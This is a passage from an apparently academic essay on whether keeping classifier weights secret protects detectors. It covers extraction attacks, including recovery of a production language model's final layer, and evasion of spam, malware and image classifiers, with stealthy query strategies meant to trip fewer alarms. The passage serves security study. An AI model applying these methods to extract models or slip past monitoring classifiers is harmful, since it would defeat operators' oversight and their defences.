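For model weights to serve as a key, an attacker must be unable to recover a useful part of them with a realistic number of queries. Whether weights meet this condition depends on the type of model and on what the operator returns. A stricter condition, that queries reveal nothing about the secret, would rule out every useful classifier, because each verdict excludes some possible weights. It would also rule out passwords, because a wrong guess eliminates one candidate.

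If a linear model returns scores, an attacker can recover its secret parameters with $D+1$ queries, where $D$ is the number of features. Suppose a service reports how far an input's score lies above or below filter A's threshold. The input (0, 0, 0) returns −10, so the threshold is 10. The inputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) return −6, −8 and −9, and subtracting −10 from each gives the weights 4, 2 and 1.

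Many services return a probability $p$ instead of a raw score. For logistic regression, a standard linear model, this makes no difference, because

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=w\cdot x+b$$

where $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant that sets the threshold. The attacker converts each probability into a score and solves the same equations. Tramèr and colleagues, in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), demonstrated extraction attacks of this kind on commercial machine-learning services run by Amazon and BigML. They also showed that leaving out the probabilities and returning only labels does not prevent extraction.

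This agrees with Lowd and Meek's result for linear filters with numerical features, whose weights an attacker can recover from verdicts alone. Some other families are much harder to extract. Goyal and Rademacher's convex bodies would take exponentially many queries to reconstruct, so a classifier built on one of them would be nearly nonextractable.

Large language models fall somewhere between these cases. Such a model scores every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its last step multiplies a list of internal numbers, perhaps a few thousand, by a large matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The scores can therefore vary in only a few thousand independent ways, however many tokens there are. An attacker who gathers enough lists of scores can count those ways to find the size of the internal list, and can then work out the matrix up to a change of coordinates.

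Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this approach in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) to recover the final matrix of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage. Hall and colleagues cite the paper as a case in which researchers were told to redact some of their findings. The attack shows that queries can extract exact parameters from a commercial language model, but it recovers only one of many layers, which is not enough to run a copy of the model.

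An attacker doesn't need to query the model if the operator distributes it. A classifier that runs on a user's device has to be stored there, and the user can analyze the file. Google, for example, shipped a phishing filter in Chrome. Liang and colleagues, in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016), reverse-engineered the filter, recovered most of its scoring rules, and used those rules to alter phishing pages so that the filter no longer caught them.

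In 2021 Apple announced a system that would compare images on users' devices with known images of child abuse. It relied on NeuralHash, a neural network that gives near-identical images the same short code. Programmers soon extracted a version of the network from Apple's operating system, and others used it to construct pairs of different images with the same code. Apple replied that this was not the version it planned to deploy. Such pairs cause false alarms rather than evasion, but anyone with the network can also compute offline which small edits will change an image's code.

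Like Kerckhoffs's army, both companies had a system whose secret part was held by a great many people. A provider that runs its filter only on its own servers avoids this problem. It still has to protect the parameters from intruders and dishonest employees, as it would a key, but the parameter file is much larger.

### Does the attack need the secret?

Even if an operator could easily replace a classifier's weights and nobody could extract them, the query bounds suggest that keeping the weights secret would not be enough. The secret protects the classifier only if an attack needs it. This third condition is an inference from the bounds, and Carlini and colleagues do not propose it. The comparison with passwords below is an argument by analogy.

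Goyal and Rademacher's convex bodies show why the extra condition matters. They are about as hard to extract as a secret can be, yet an attacker can evade every one of them by stepping just past one corner, without learning any of the secret.

With a password check, by contrast, an attacker who guesses nine of ten letters correctly gets the same refusal as one who gets them all wrong. If the password is ten random lower-case letters, each refusal eliminates only one of about 141 trillion candidates and gives no hint about which letter to change. Getting in requires the exact password, so this attacker can't reach the goal without recovering the whole secret.

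Now suppose the check also reports how many letters at the start of the guess are correct. The attacker can try up to 26 letters in the first position, keep the right one, and move on to the next position. This takes at most 260 guesses. The password is as long, as random and as easy to replace as before, but it no longer protects the account because the attacker can find each letter separately.

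An attacker can use a classifier's verdicts in a similar way. When the flagged class is convex, each verdict in the corner search lets the attacker settle a whole range of inputs, so thousands of queries can be enough, even though the weights have vastly more possible values than a ten-letter password.

The classifier's job also gives the attacker a starting point. A useful mail filter has to accept ordinary email, so any spammer can write a message that passes, then search between that message and the spam for the place where the verdict changes. Someone attacking a password can't search this way, because the check rejects practically every string and finding one it accepts already completes the attack.

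Some classifiers resemble password checks. Lowd and Meek give an example of a classifier that lets through exactly two inputs, where knowing one gives an attacker almost no clue to the other. Under straight-line distance, the ball with a slice cut off has a similar effect on an attacker who insists on the nearest way out. In both cases, the weights contain information that the attacker needs and cannot easily find with queries. However, the attacker facing the ball can settle for an input that is farther away, whereas a nearly correct password does not work.

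Kerckhoffs's first requirement, that the enemy must be unable to break the cipher in practice, is cryptography's version of this condition. He describes a coded dispatch that reached the French war ministry during the Russo-Turkish war, while the official in charge of ciphers was away. The minister did not know the key, so he asked a staff officer to try to read the dispatch without it. The officer succeeded within hours, although nobody had leaked the key.

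A large number of possible keys does not guarantee security either. A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter with another according to a secret table, and about $4\times10^{26}$ tables are possible. Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of encrypted English are usually enough to leave a single solution. A message that short seldom includes the whole alphabet, so a codebreaker can read it without knowing the table's entries for the missing letters. Similarly, a spammer can get a message past a filter without knowing most of the filter's weights.

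Perfect secrecy, as Shannon defined it, would rule this out. A cipher has perfect secrecy if seeing the encrypted text doesn't change the probability the enemy assigns to any possible message. The definition concerns the message because that is what the enemy wants, and the key is only a means of protecting it. For a classifier to meet the same standard, an attacker would have to learn nothing from its verdicts about which easy changes evade it. A detector that gives ordinary users truthful verdicts can hardly meet that standard.

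### What publication costs a classifier

An operator may still have good reason to keep its weights secret. Hall and colleagues note that many AI systems optimise a metric that stands in for a real goal, and that disclosing the metric can make it easier to game. They conclude that releasing the full details can make a system less useful for its purpose, an idea with no good parallel in computer security. A well-designed cipher encrypts just as well after its inventor publishes it. But if a mail provider announces that "thesis" lowers a message's spam score by 3, spammers will start adding "thesis", and the word will no longer indicate a legitimate message.

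This weakens the other two claims less than it weakens the advice to publish. A provider can withhold the weights for this reason and still assume, when it tests the filter, that spammers have them. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that withholding also has a drawback, because the metric is essential to how the system works and outsiders who cannot see it will understand the system poorly. Some people who call for transparency specifically want to know what a system optimises.

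Kerckhoffs's second requirement is that a system can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. A classifier that stops working when people learn what it measures fails this requirement. How much trouble disclosure causes depends on whether people can change a feature without changing what it is supposed to indicate. If a spam filter treats the word "thesis" as a sign of legitimate mail, a spammer can add it to an advertisement for pills. If the filter instead gives credit to senders whose mail has drawn no complaints for a year, a spammer who reads the rule still has to spend a year sending mail that nobody complains about.

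## The case against relying on secret parameters, premise by premise

The query bounds seem to show that hiding a classifier's parameters is pointless. They rest on assumptions, though, and a mail provider or an antivirus company could reject several of them. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The attacker sees the classifier's verdicts.
2. The attacker knows the features and can build a real input for any point they want to query.
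3. The classifier stays fixed during the search.
4. Queries are cheap and go unpunished.
5. Real classifiers are no harder to search than the families in the theorem.

If all five premises hold, an attacker who doesn't know the parameters can still find a low-cost evading input, so keeping the parameters secret does not protect the classifier.

Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker can query any point, sees the classifier's decision each time, and faces a classifier that doesn't change. They concede that real settings may differ. They count queries but don't estimate what each one costs, and their theorem covers only classifiers in which one class is a convex set.

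Even if a premise is false for some detector, secrecy may not protect that detector. The attacker may have another way to evade it, or whatever makes the premise false may be just as much of an obstacle to someone who has the parameters.

### Premise 1: the attacker sees the verdicts

Some detectors never show their results to the people whose activity they classify. An intrusion detector monitors a company's network traffic and alerts the company's staff, so an intruder may learn they were detected only when someone locks them out. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that such systems are not designed for outsiders to query. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) describe Facebook's spam filter as a stack of layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. Its output depends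 on several of these layers and is not immediate, so a spammer whose post disappears some time later cannot tell which layer flagged it or why.

Silent filtering makes secret parameters more valuable. Anyone who had the parameters could compute the verdicts themselves, so the operator would gain nothing by withholding the verdicts. An attacker who has neither the parameters nor the verdicts can't carry out the corner search.

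But a filter has to hide its scores everywhere, and Proofpoint's email filter exposed them in message headers. The scores were there mainly so that customers could see the results in other tools. If a customer had not set the product to check recipients, the customer's mail server bounced misaddressed messages back with the scores attached, so a stranger could collect them without an account or a break-in. *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists the possibility of building a copycat model from these scores as a flaw in the product.

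Proofpoint had not meant to answer outsiders' queries, but outsiders received its filter's scores, which are more informative than the verdicts that the theorem requires. Whether they received scores depended on how each customer had configured its servers, which Proofpoint could advise on but did not control. Outsiders copied the filter even though its parameters never leaked.

The case is weaker as evidence that attackers could get spam delivered. The copied scores came from a single engine, and Proofpoint says the vast majority of its customers also ran a second engine. According to the NVD entry, the copy helps an attacker get better scores to try to get emails delivered, but this doesn't show that the emails arrived.

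An attacker who gets no feedback from the classifier can't search systematically for an input that evades it, but can still guess. *A No-Defense Defense* cites the argument that the most practical attacks on intrusion detectors are blind changes to the traffic, which require no queries and no knowledge of the model.

The premise is safe for a public mail service, where anyone can open an account, and for antivirus software that anyone can buy. It is doubtful for intrusion detectors and for layered filters that respond late.

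### Premise 2: the attacker can build whatever they want to query

The theorem lets the attacker query any list of feature values, but a malware author can only submit files. The detector converts each file into a list of numbers by a feature mapping,

$$\varphi:\mathcal{Z}\to\mathcal{X}$$

where $\mathcal{Z}$ contains the possible files and $\mathcal{X}$ the possible lists. DREBIN, an Android malware detector that researchers often use as a test case, records whether an app contains particular permissions, web addresses and other components. Someone who knows the features can compute the list for any app, but there is no general way to turn a list back into a working app. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, in *Classifier Evasion*, note that several emails can also share one list of features.

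Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out what an attack has to achieve when it must produce a real object. The attacker can make only certain kinds of change. The altered program must still do its job, look plausible to a human inspector, and survive automatic processing such as the removal of unused code. Meeting these constraints usually alters features that the attacker did not mean to touch. If the attacker plans the change δ to an input $x$, the detector sees

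$$x+\delta+\eta$$

where η stands for these side-effect features.

Filter A has weights (4, 2, 1) and flags scores above 10. Suppose that whenever the attacker lowers feature 1 by one unit, feature 3 rises by half a unit, and the attacker cannot undo this. Without this side effect, lowering feature 1 by 1.75 turns (3, 2, 1) into an input that just passes. With it, the same change produces (1.25, 2, 1.875), which scores 10.875, and the filter flags it. The attacker has to lower feature 1 by 2, which gives (1, 2, 2) and a score of exactly 10. The total change across all features rises from 1.75 to 3.

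Publishing the weights would not bring the cost back down, because 3 is now the minimum for every attacker. Such side effects therefore make evasion harder whether or not the parameters are secret. But they also remove the corner search's guarantee, because the attacker can no longer reach the corners.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack with real objects can exist only if an attack on the feature lists exists. The reverse holds if the attacker knows how to change a real object so that its features take any permitted values. Images, unlike software, come close to meeting this condition, because an attacker can alter each pixel independently.

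Experiments on software suggest that attackers can cross the gap, though less easily than researchers first reported. Using 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, Pierazzi and colleagues reported evading DREBIN and a hardened version of it in a few minutes per app on average. They gave their attacker perfect knowledge of the detector, citing Kerckhoffs, so the result does not show what someone without the parameters could do. In *DroidBreaker* (2026), Scano, Soi and colleagues found that earlier methods, including this one, often produced apps that failed to build or no longer worked as intended. Earlier researchers had mostly checked only that an altered app would install and start.

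Scano and colleagues ran each original app and its altered version on a physical phone and compared the two versions' logs and calls to the operating system. With this stricter test, their own attack still achieved high evasion rates against four detectors. It also roughly halved detections by commercial scanners on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. One version of the attack works without the parameters or the feature mapping and needs few queries, but it uses the detector's numerical score. Keeping both the parameters and the features secret can therefore fail to prevent evasion if the operator exposes scores, though this result doesn't extend to operators who return only verdicts.

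For some detectors, building a working file that evades detection is easy. In July 2019 the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber announced that it could get known malware past the antivirus product of Cylance, owned by BlackBerry. Its researchers had access to the product but no inside help. According to Skylight's summary, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, they analysed the engine and its model and found a strong bias in favour of files that resembled a particular game. They exploited this bias by appending text to malicious files, without rewriting the programs. Skylight reported success with all of the ten most common malware samples of May 2019 and with close to 90% of a larger set of 384.

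BlackBerry (2019) denied that the bypass was universal and said that it defeated one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an advisory from a body that tracks software flaws, gives the reported success rate as about 85% and Cylance's internal figure as 50%. It adds that the bypass would take little effort either way and that unsophisticated attackers could use it.

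Skylight learned which features mattered from a product that Cylance had distributed to its customers, so the case is evidence about how secrets leak but provides little evidence about queries. It also shows that a detector can use features that an attacker can freely change without breaking the file. Appending text leaves the original program intact, but inserting components into an Android app can stop it from working.

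Hidden parameters do add some protection here, because the attacker has to build a file for every query. An attacker who knows the parameters can work out the changes in advance and build one file, or a handful if side effects spoil the first attempts. The bound of 14,000 queries for a thousand features would mean 14,000 working files, which would take a single machine almost ten days at one minute each. An attacker can use more machines, or use a better method than the general search, as Scano and colleagues did.

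### Premise 3: the classifier stays fixed

Operators keep changing the detectors they deploy. BlackBerry called its models "living models" that need periodic retraining, and was on its sixth generation by 2019. Scano and colleagues observe that Android detectors' performance decays quickly as malware evolves, so operators have to retrain them even if no one is probing them. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) faults earlier reviews of evasion attacks for ignoring that modern models change.

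An update wipes out what an attacker has learned only if it changes verdicts near the attacker's input. Replacing filter A with filter B, for instance, would not disturb the 26-query search. If every update did wipe out that knowledge, and an operator updated every five minutes, as Proofpoint says it does with its spam rules, an attacker who needed 14,000 queries would have to send about 47 a second to finish in time.

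Even when an update moves the boundary, the attacker needs only one query to check that the best evading input so far still passes. Confirming that no other passing input is much better for the attacker takes up to $2D$ queries, because all the corners have to be tested again. Updates therefore hinder an attacker who insists on a near-optimal input far more than one who only wants an input that works today.

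Operators can most reliably close an evasion they have seen, as Cylance had in this case. Skylight published its findings on 18 July 2019 without telling the company first (Loeb, 2019, *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*), and by 21 July Cylance had a patch. BlackBerry said it had added controls to detect tampering with the features, adjusted the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

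The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to block the particular text Skylight had used and to make similar tricks harder to find. But it judged that the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering, and it advised customers to add other layers of protection. It based that judgment on attacks on neural networks in other fields, such as facial recognition, and its advisory reports no test of the patched product. CERT acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files would limit such attacks.

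A criminal who found the same weakness would have kept it secret, so Cylance would have had no reason to remove those features in particular. The bypass would have kept working until a routine update happened to close it.

No general theorem establishes what happens when a classifier learns during the attack. In *Classifier Evasion*, Nelson and colleagues ask whether a detector that retrains on the attacker's queries would converge on the true boundary or let the attacker mislead and evade it at the same time. Someone has to label those queries, and if the operator labels them all malicious, including the harmless ones, the detector may block the evasion but also start to block legitimate users.

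Taken literally, this premise is false for most commercial detectors. But the argument requires only that the part of the boundary the attacker cares about stay the same during the search and the attack that follows. A mailing that takes an hour requires much less stability than malware that has to stay hidden for months.

### Premise 4: queries are cheap and go unpunished

Nelson and colleagues explicitly leave covertness out of their analysis, so their query bounds count a query that sets off an alarm the same as one that passes.

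Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is the wrong price. A social media user can upload a thousand holiday pictures without trouble, but someone whose uploads keep setting off the nudity filter may lose the account. They propose to measure an attack by

$$\text{cost}=Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

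where $Q_{\text{total}}$ counts all queries, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ counts those that the classifier flags, and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is much larger than $c_0$.

By this measure, the corner search is very conspicuous. In the example with filters A and B, the classifier flagged 24 of the 26 queries. An attacker who wants a guarantee cannot avoid flagged queries, because only flagged inputs can show how far a convex flagged class extends. The proof of the lower bound by Nelson and colleagues implies that, in the worst case, at least $D$ queries must be flagged, where $D$ is the number of features, so a classifier with a thousand features would flag at least a thousand queries, however many harmless ones the attacker adds.

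Attacks designed for neural networks give no such guarantee and set off fewer alarms, though still many. Debenedetti and colleagues ran five of them against an image classifier, treating the class the attacker wanted to escape as the flagged class. The counts below are medians for getting within a fixed small distance of the original image. The straight-line (ℓ2) and largest-change (ℓ∞) figures cannot be compared with each other.

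| Attack | Distance | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | ℓ2 | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ2 | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ2 | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ2 | 1,752 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| RayS | ℓ∞ | 328 | 244 |

Counting only flagged queries leaves these attacks in the same order. The order changes once Debenedetti and colleagues redesign the attacks to avoid alarms.

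Their idea comes from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. All these attacks look for the boundary between an input that passes and one that the classifier flags, and most use bisection. Bisection takes about 10 queries to locate the boundary to one part in a thousand, and the classifier flags about half of them. An attacker who instead starts on the passing side and moves towards the boundary in small steps may need up to 1,000 queries, but the classifier flags only the last one. Taking large steps first and small ones afterwards requires at most about 63 queries, and the classifier flags two of them.

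The best method depends on the penalty for an alarm. With these numbers, the two-stage search beats bisection once an alarm counts as more than about 18 ordinary queries. Moving in small steps all the way beats the two-stage search only once an alarm counts as more than about 940.

This change favours OPT, which comes last among the ℓ2 attacks in the table. OPT measures the distance to the boundary in many directions, whereas Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump mostly make a yes-or-no check in each direction. About half of those checks are flagged, and there is no obvious way to lower that share. A distance measurement can yield about ten bits of information with one flagged query, compared with two bits per flagged query for the yes-or-no checks. The stealthy version of OPT therefore needs fewer flagged queries than ordinary Sign-OPT or HopSkipJump, although both make fewer queries in total.

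The savings vary by attack. Depending on the task, the stealthy version of RayS needs 103 to 181 flagged queries, less than half as many as the original, but makes two to three and a half times as many unflagged ones. The stealthy version of HopSkipJump under straight-line distance reduces flagged queries by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 and increases unflagged ones by a factor of 350 to 1,400. Debenedetti and colleagues consider such a trade worthwhile only if a flagged query hurts the attacker about a thousand times as much as an unflagged one.

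They also tried RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images, whose parameters they did not have. Over 200 test images, the stealthy version needed a median of 79 flagged queries to reach the target distance, while the original needed 172. The changes were visible but did not disguise what the images showed. The detector's owner sells access to it and expects such images, so nobody was punished for submitting them. If a platform closed each account after ten flagged queries, an attacker who made 79 would need eight accounts for one picture.

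Attackers can get around a ban by buying more accounts, as Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge. *Classifier Evasion* noted in 2010 that attackers also open several webmail accounts or slow their probing to avoid suspicion. These tactics make the attack slower or more expensive, which is the purpose of a penalty. Rate limits, randomised answers and the detection of suspicious query sequences slow the attack further, raise its cost, or make each answer less reliable.

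Penalties for queries protect a classifier only to the extent that attackers need queries, and attackers need them largely because the parameters are secret.

Query counts can still be a misleading measure of an attacker's effort. In a 2021 contest, entrants had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. Apruzzese and colleagues report that the winning team used 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing. The winners saved queries by spending more of their own time, which the contest did not score and research papers rarely measure.

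### Premise 5: real classifiers are no harder to search

Little has been proved about whether secret parameters prevent evasion of classifiers outside the convex families that the theorem covers. *Classifier Evasion* cites only one positive result for such classifiers, Lowd and Meek's factor-of-two guarantee for linear filters whose features are either present or absent. It leaves the question open for support vector machines with non-linear kernels, which produce a curved boundary by comparing each input with selected training examples.

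An efficient search looks hopeless when the classes have certain shapes. If the flagged class is a single connected region with many dents in its surface, a search that always moves closer to the attacker's preferred input can get stuck in the wrong dent. If the passing class comes in separate pieces, the search may miss one that lies right next to that input. Nelson and colleagues suspect that only an attacker who can exploit some known structure will succeed in such cases. A support vector machine may have such structure, since an attacker who found its few key examples could reconstruct the whole boundary.

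Layered filters raise a related problem even if each layer is simple. Suppose a message has to get past two linear filters. Each filter alone has a convex flagged class, so the corner search needs at most $2DL$ queries. The combined system flags whatever either filter flags, and the union of two half-spaces is not generally convex. The set of messages that pass both filters is convex, but the best general method for that case takes on the order of $D^5$ queries. A more efficient method may exist for two linear layers, but the theorem does not provide one.

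However, evasion that is hard in the worst case may not be hard in the typical case, and an attacker needs only one acceptable input for one classifier. Debenedetti and colleagues had no guarantee for the commercial image detector and no reason to think that either of its classes was convex, yet their search succeeded, typically after triggering 79 alarms.

An operator whose model is not convex is right to say that the theorem does not apply. But nobody has proved that the boundary of an ordinary neural network is hard to search, so the operator can't rely on a lower bound on the difficulty of evasion either.

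### What attackers do in practice

All five premises concern an attacker who searches systematically. After practitioners at a seminar said that "real attackers guess", Apruzzese and colleagues investigated whether such systematic attackers exist. They found no real incident in the AI Incident Database that stemmed from adversarial examples or from the use of gradients, the calculations that show how each small change to an input would affect a model's score. The database lists the Cylance bypass, but researchers carried it out.

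They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector used deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing samples and sent them to human experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that phishers have used for decades. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) later described the 9,000 as sites that evaded the detector, which overstates the finding, because the detector had flagged them for human review.

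An attacker who relies on knowledge of phishing does not need the parameters, so the apparent absence of the attacks that the theory describes should not reassure operators who keep their parameters secret. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) similarly suggests that a real attacker might make random changes and keep the best one instead of computing gradients.

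The evidence also comes mostly from attacks on detectors whose parameters are already secret. Attackers may avoid gradients because guessing is easier, or because they cannot get the parameters needed to compute them. If the second explanation is right, secrecy has been working, and publishing the parameters would change what attackers do. We cannot tell which explanation is right by observing only attackers who face hidden models, and successful evasions are the least likely to reach an incident database. Apruzzese and colleagues answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

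### What the premises license

If an operator gives verdicts to anyone who asks and does nothing about people whose files are repeatedly flagged, hiding the parameters is not enough to keep a patient attacker from evading a detector with a searchable boundary. The argument supports this conclusion, but not the broader claim that secret parameters never protect a classifier. Frequent updates weaken the conclusion only if they change verdicts in the region the attacker is searching. The difficulty of building working files weakens it less than it first appears to, because much of that difficulty would remain if the operator published everything.

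The argument depends most on the premise that queries take little effort and go unpunished. Silent filtering would block a systematic search more completely than penalties would, but few operators can hide verdicts from their own users. Almost any operator who can tell its users apart can penalise flagged queries, and the penalties work because secrecy forces the attacker to query the classifier. An operator who hides the parameters but ignores flagged queries only delays the attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common. Secret parameters can be part of such a defence if someone monitors the queries.

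## Attacks on neural networks whose parameters are hidden

Nelson and colleagues' guarantee does not cover neural networks, whose classes need not be convex. An attacker could still run the corner search against one, but a network that flags every corner may pass an input between them. The search would also be slow. Researchers usually shrink photographs to 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 features, so testing the corners at a single distance from the original input would take 301,056 queries.

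The case for or against hiding a network's parameters therefore rests on experiments. An attacker without the parameters can search for an evading input with decision queries, or attack a model of their own and hope that the result also fools the hidden one. Most experiments use image classifiers with ten or a thousand classes instead of two. An altered image "passes" if the network gives it a wrong label, and the size of the change is usually measured as the straight-line (ℓ2) distance from the original image.

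### Following the boundary

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced what they describe as the first effective decision-query attack on large networks and natural photographs. Their Boundary Attack starts from an image that the network already mislabels, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original image. Each round takes a small random step that keeps the same distance from the original, then a small step closer. The attacker keeps the new image if the network still gives a wrong label, and otherwise discards it and tries another step.

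The attacker also uses the classifier's decisions to set the step size. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of all sideways steps should produce inputs that still evade the classifier. If far fewer do, the boundary curves too much at that scale, and the attacker shortens the steps. The attack ends when the steps towards the original input have shrunk to almost nothing.

This wastes queries, because the attacker learns nothing from a discarded image except that it failed. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the failures as well. Each round of their attack, HopSkipJump, has three steps:

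1. Bisect between the current passing image and the original until the image lies just on the passing side of the boundary.
2. Try many tiny random steps from there, 100 in the first round and more later, and use the verdicts to estimate which way the boundary faces.
3. Move in that direction, further into the passing region, halving the move until the image passes. The next round's bisection then brings the image back towards the original.

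The estimate in the second step is an average,

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\varphi(x+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

where $x$ is the image at the boundary, $u_b$ is a random direction, δ is the small step length, and φ is 1 if the altered image passes and −1 if it does not. Sideways movements tend to cancel out, and what remains points roughly straight across the boundary. A white-box attacker would get this direction from the gradient.

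An attack on filter A, which has weights (4, 2, 1) and a threshold of 10, illustrates a round. The attacker wants to submit (3, 2, 1) and has found (1.25, 2, 1), which just passes at a distance of 1.75. If the estimate is perfect, the attacker learns from the random steps that the score falls fastest in the direction (−4, −2, −1). The attacker moves 1.75 units that way, then bisects back towards (3, 2, 1) to reach a boundary point near (1.47, 1.64, 0.82), at a distance of 1.58. A second round reduces the distance to 1.54, close to the minimum of 1.53.

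For a linear filter, this direction gives the attacker all the weights up to scale, so the attacker has extracted the filter as well as evaded it. A neural network's boundary curves, so a direction measured at one point is accurate only near that point. The attacker also collects far too little information to recover the network. HopSkipJump uses only a yes or no from each query, so 20,000 queries yield at most 20,000 bits. ResNet-50, a standard image network, has roughly 25 million weights, so this is less than one bit per thousand weights. As in the convex case, the attacker finds a good evading input but learns almost nothing about the rest of the classifier.

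Unlike in the convex case, the attacker has no proof that the input is near-optimal. Chen and colleagues prove only that their method, given exact directions and a smooth enough boundary, would converge to a point where the boundary is perpendicular to the line from the original input. A closer evading input may exist elsewhere. The method would fail on the ball with one slice cut off, the shape that made straight-line evasion so hard for convex classes. Every point on the round part of the ball already meets this condition, so the attacker would stop there immediately without looking for the slice.

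Tests on real networks are more favourable to the attacker. When Brendel and colleagues ran their attack ten times on the same image, it reached basically two different solutions, at similar distances from the original. On ResNet-50, the attack found changes comparable in size to those of the best white-box attacks, but it took about 1.2 million queries per image. DeepFool, a white-box attack, evaluated the same network about 7 times and computed its gradient 37 times.

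### Queries against distortion

HopSkipJump needs far fewer queries than the Boundary Attack. Chen and colleagues compared the two on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, which has 32 × 32 pixel pictures in ten classes, and on 100 images from ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes. The table gives the median distance from the original image after a fixed number of queries, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Both target classifiers are versions of ResNet.

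| Images | Attacker's goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | any wrong label | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | any wrong label | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | a chosen label | Boundary Attack | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | a chosen label | HopSkipJump | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet | any wrong label | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
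| ImageNet | any wrong label | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet | a chosen label | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| ImageNet | a chosen label | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

The distances look larger on ImageNet because the images have about fifty times as many colour values. A distance of 9.75 there corresponds to a typical change of about 6 brightness levels out of 255, and a distance of 0.84 to about half a level.

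Comparison with a white-box attack gives some idea of how much protection hiding the parameters provides. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which computes gradients from the weights, reaches an average distance of 0.33 on CIFAR-10 when it aims for a chosen label. HopSkipJump matches this with 5,000 to 10,000 queries. On ImageNet, the white-box attack reaches 0.96, and HopSkipJump does not come close within 25,000 queries. It reaches that distance only when any wrong label will do, which takes 10,000 to 15,000 queries. Hiding the parameters therefore forced the attacker to make several thousand queries on small images. For a chosen label on large photographs, it also left the attacker with a distance more than ten times that of the white-box attack after 20,000 queries.

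Evading a detector with two classes falls somewhere between these goals. The attacker has to reach the one class that the detector lets through, rather than any of 999 wrong labels. The figures for "any wrong label" may therefore make evading a detector look easier than it is.

Sending the queries for any of these attacks would not take long. Google's image service accepted 1,800 requests a minute in 2019, so 20,000 queries would have taken about eleven minutes, provided nobody acted when the detector flagged many of them.

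Live services can be harder to attack than research networks. Brendel and colleagues attacked two models run by the company Clarifai, one that names brands in photographs and one that names celebrities. They used only the top label and ignored the confidence scores Clarifai supplied. Some images needed changes as small as those on the research networks, but for most the mean squared change was ten thousand to a hundred thousand times as large, and some of the results had slightly visible noise. Brendel and colleagues displayed only five examples for each model, so the test shows that the attack can work on a live service but not how often it does.

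Later attacks save queries by locating the decision boundary less often or less precisely. Locating it in one direction takes several queries, but checking whether it is closer in a new direction than in the best one so far takes only one. *DeltaBound Attack* (Rossi, 2022) runs this check first and measures only the directions that pass. On ImageNet it also limits the search to smooth, low-frequency patterns, because 1,000 queries cannot explore 150,528 dimensions. The attacker's general knowledge of images makes up for the lack of queries, much as knowledge of phishing did for the contest entrants. *ADBA* (2024) compares pairs of directions using an approximate boundary position, and reports outperforming four leading decision-query attacks on six ImageNet networks.

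In Debenedetti and colleagues' 2023 comparison, RayS typically needed only a few hundred queries. Query counts in these image results fell quickly, from over a million to hundreds or thousands. But the results all predate 2025 and come mostly from research networks, so they don't establish how many queries a detector deployed in 2026 would withstand. Scano and colleagues' 2026 Android attack needs few queries, but its task is easier because it uses the detector's scores.

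### Training a substitute

An attacker who wants to send the hidden model fewer queries, or none that look like an attack, can instead attack a substitute model that the attacker owns. This method depends on transfer, which occurs when an input made to mislead the substitute also misleads the hidden model.

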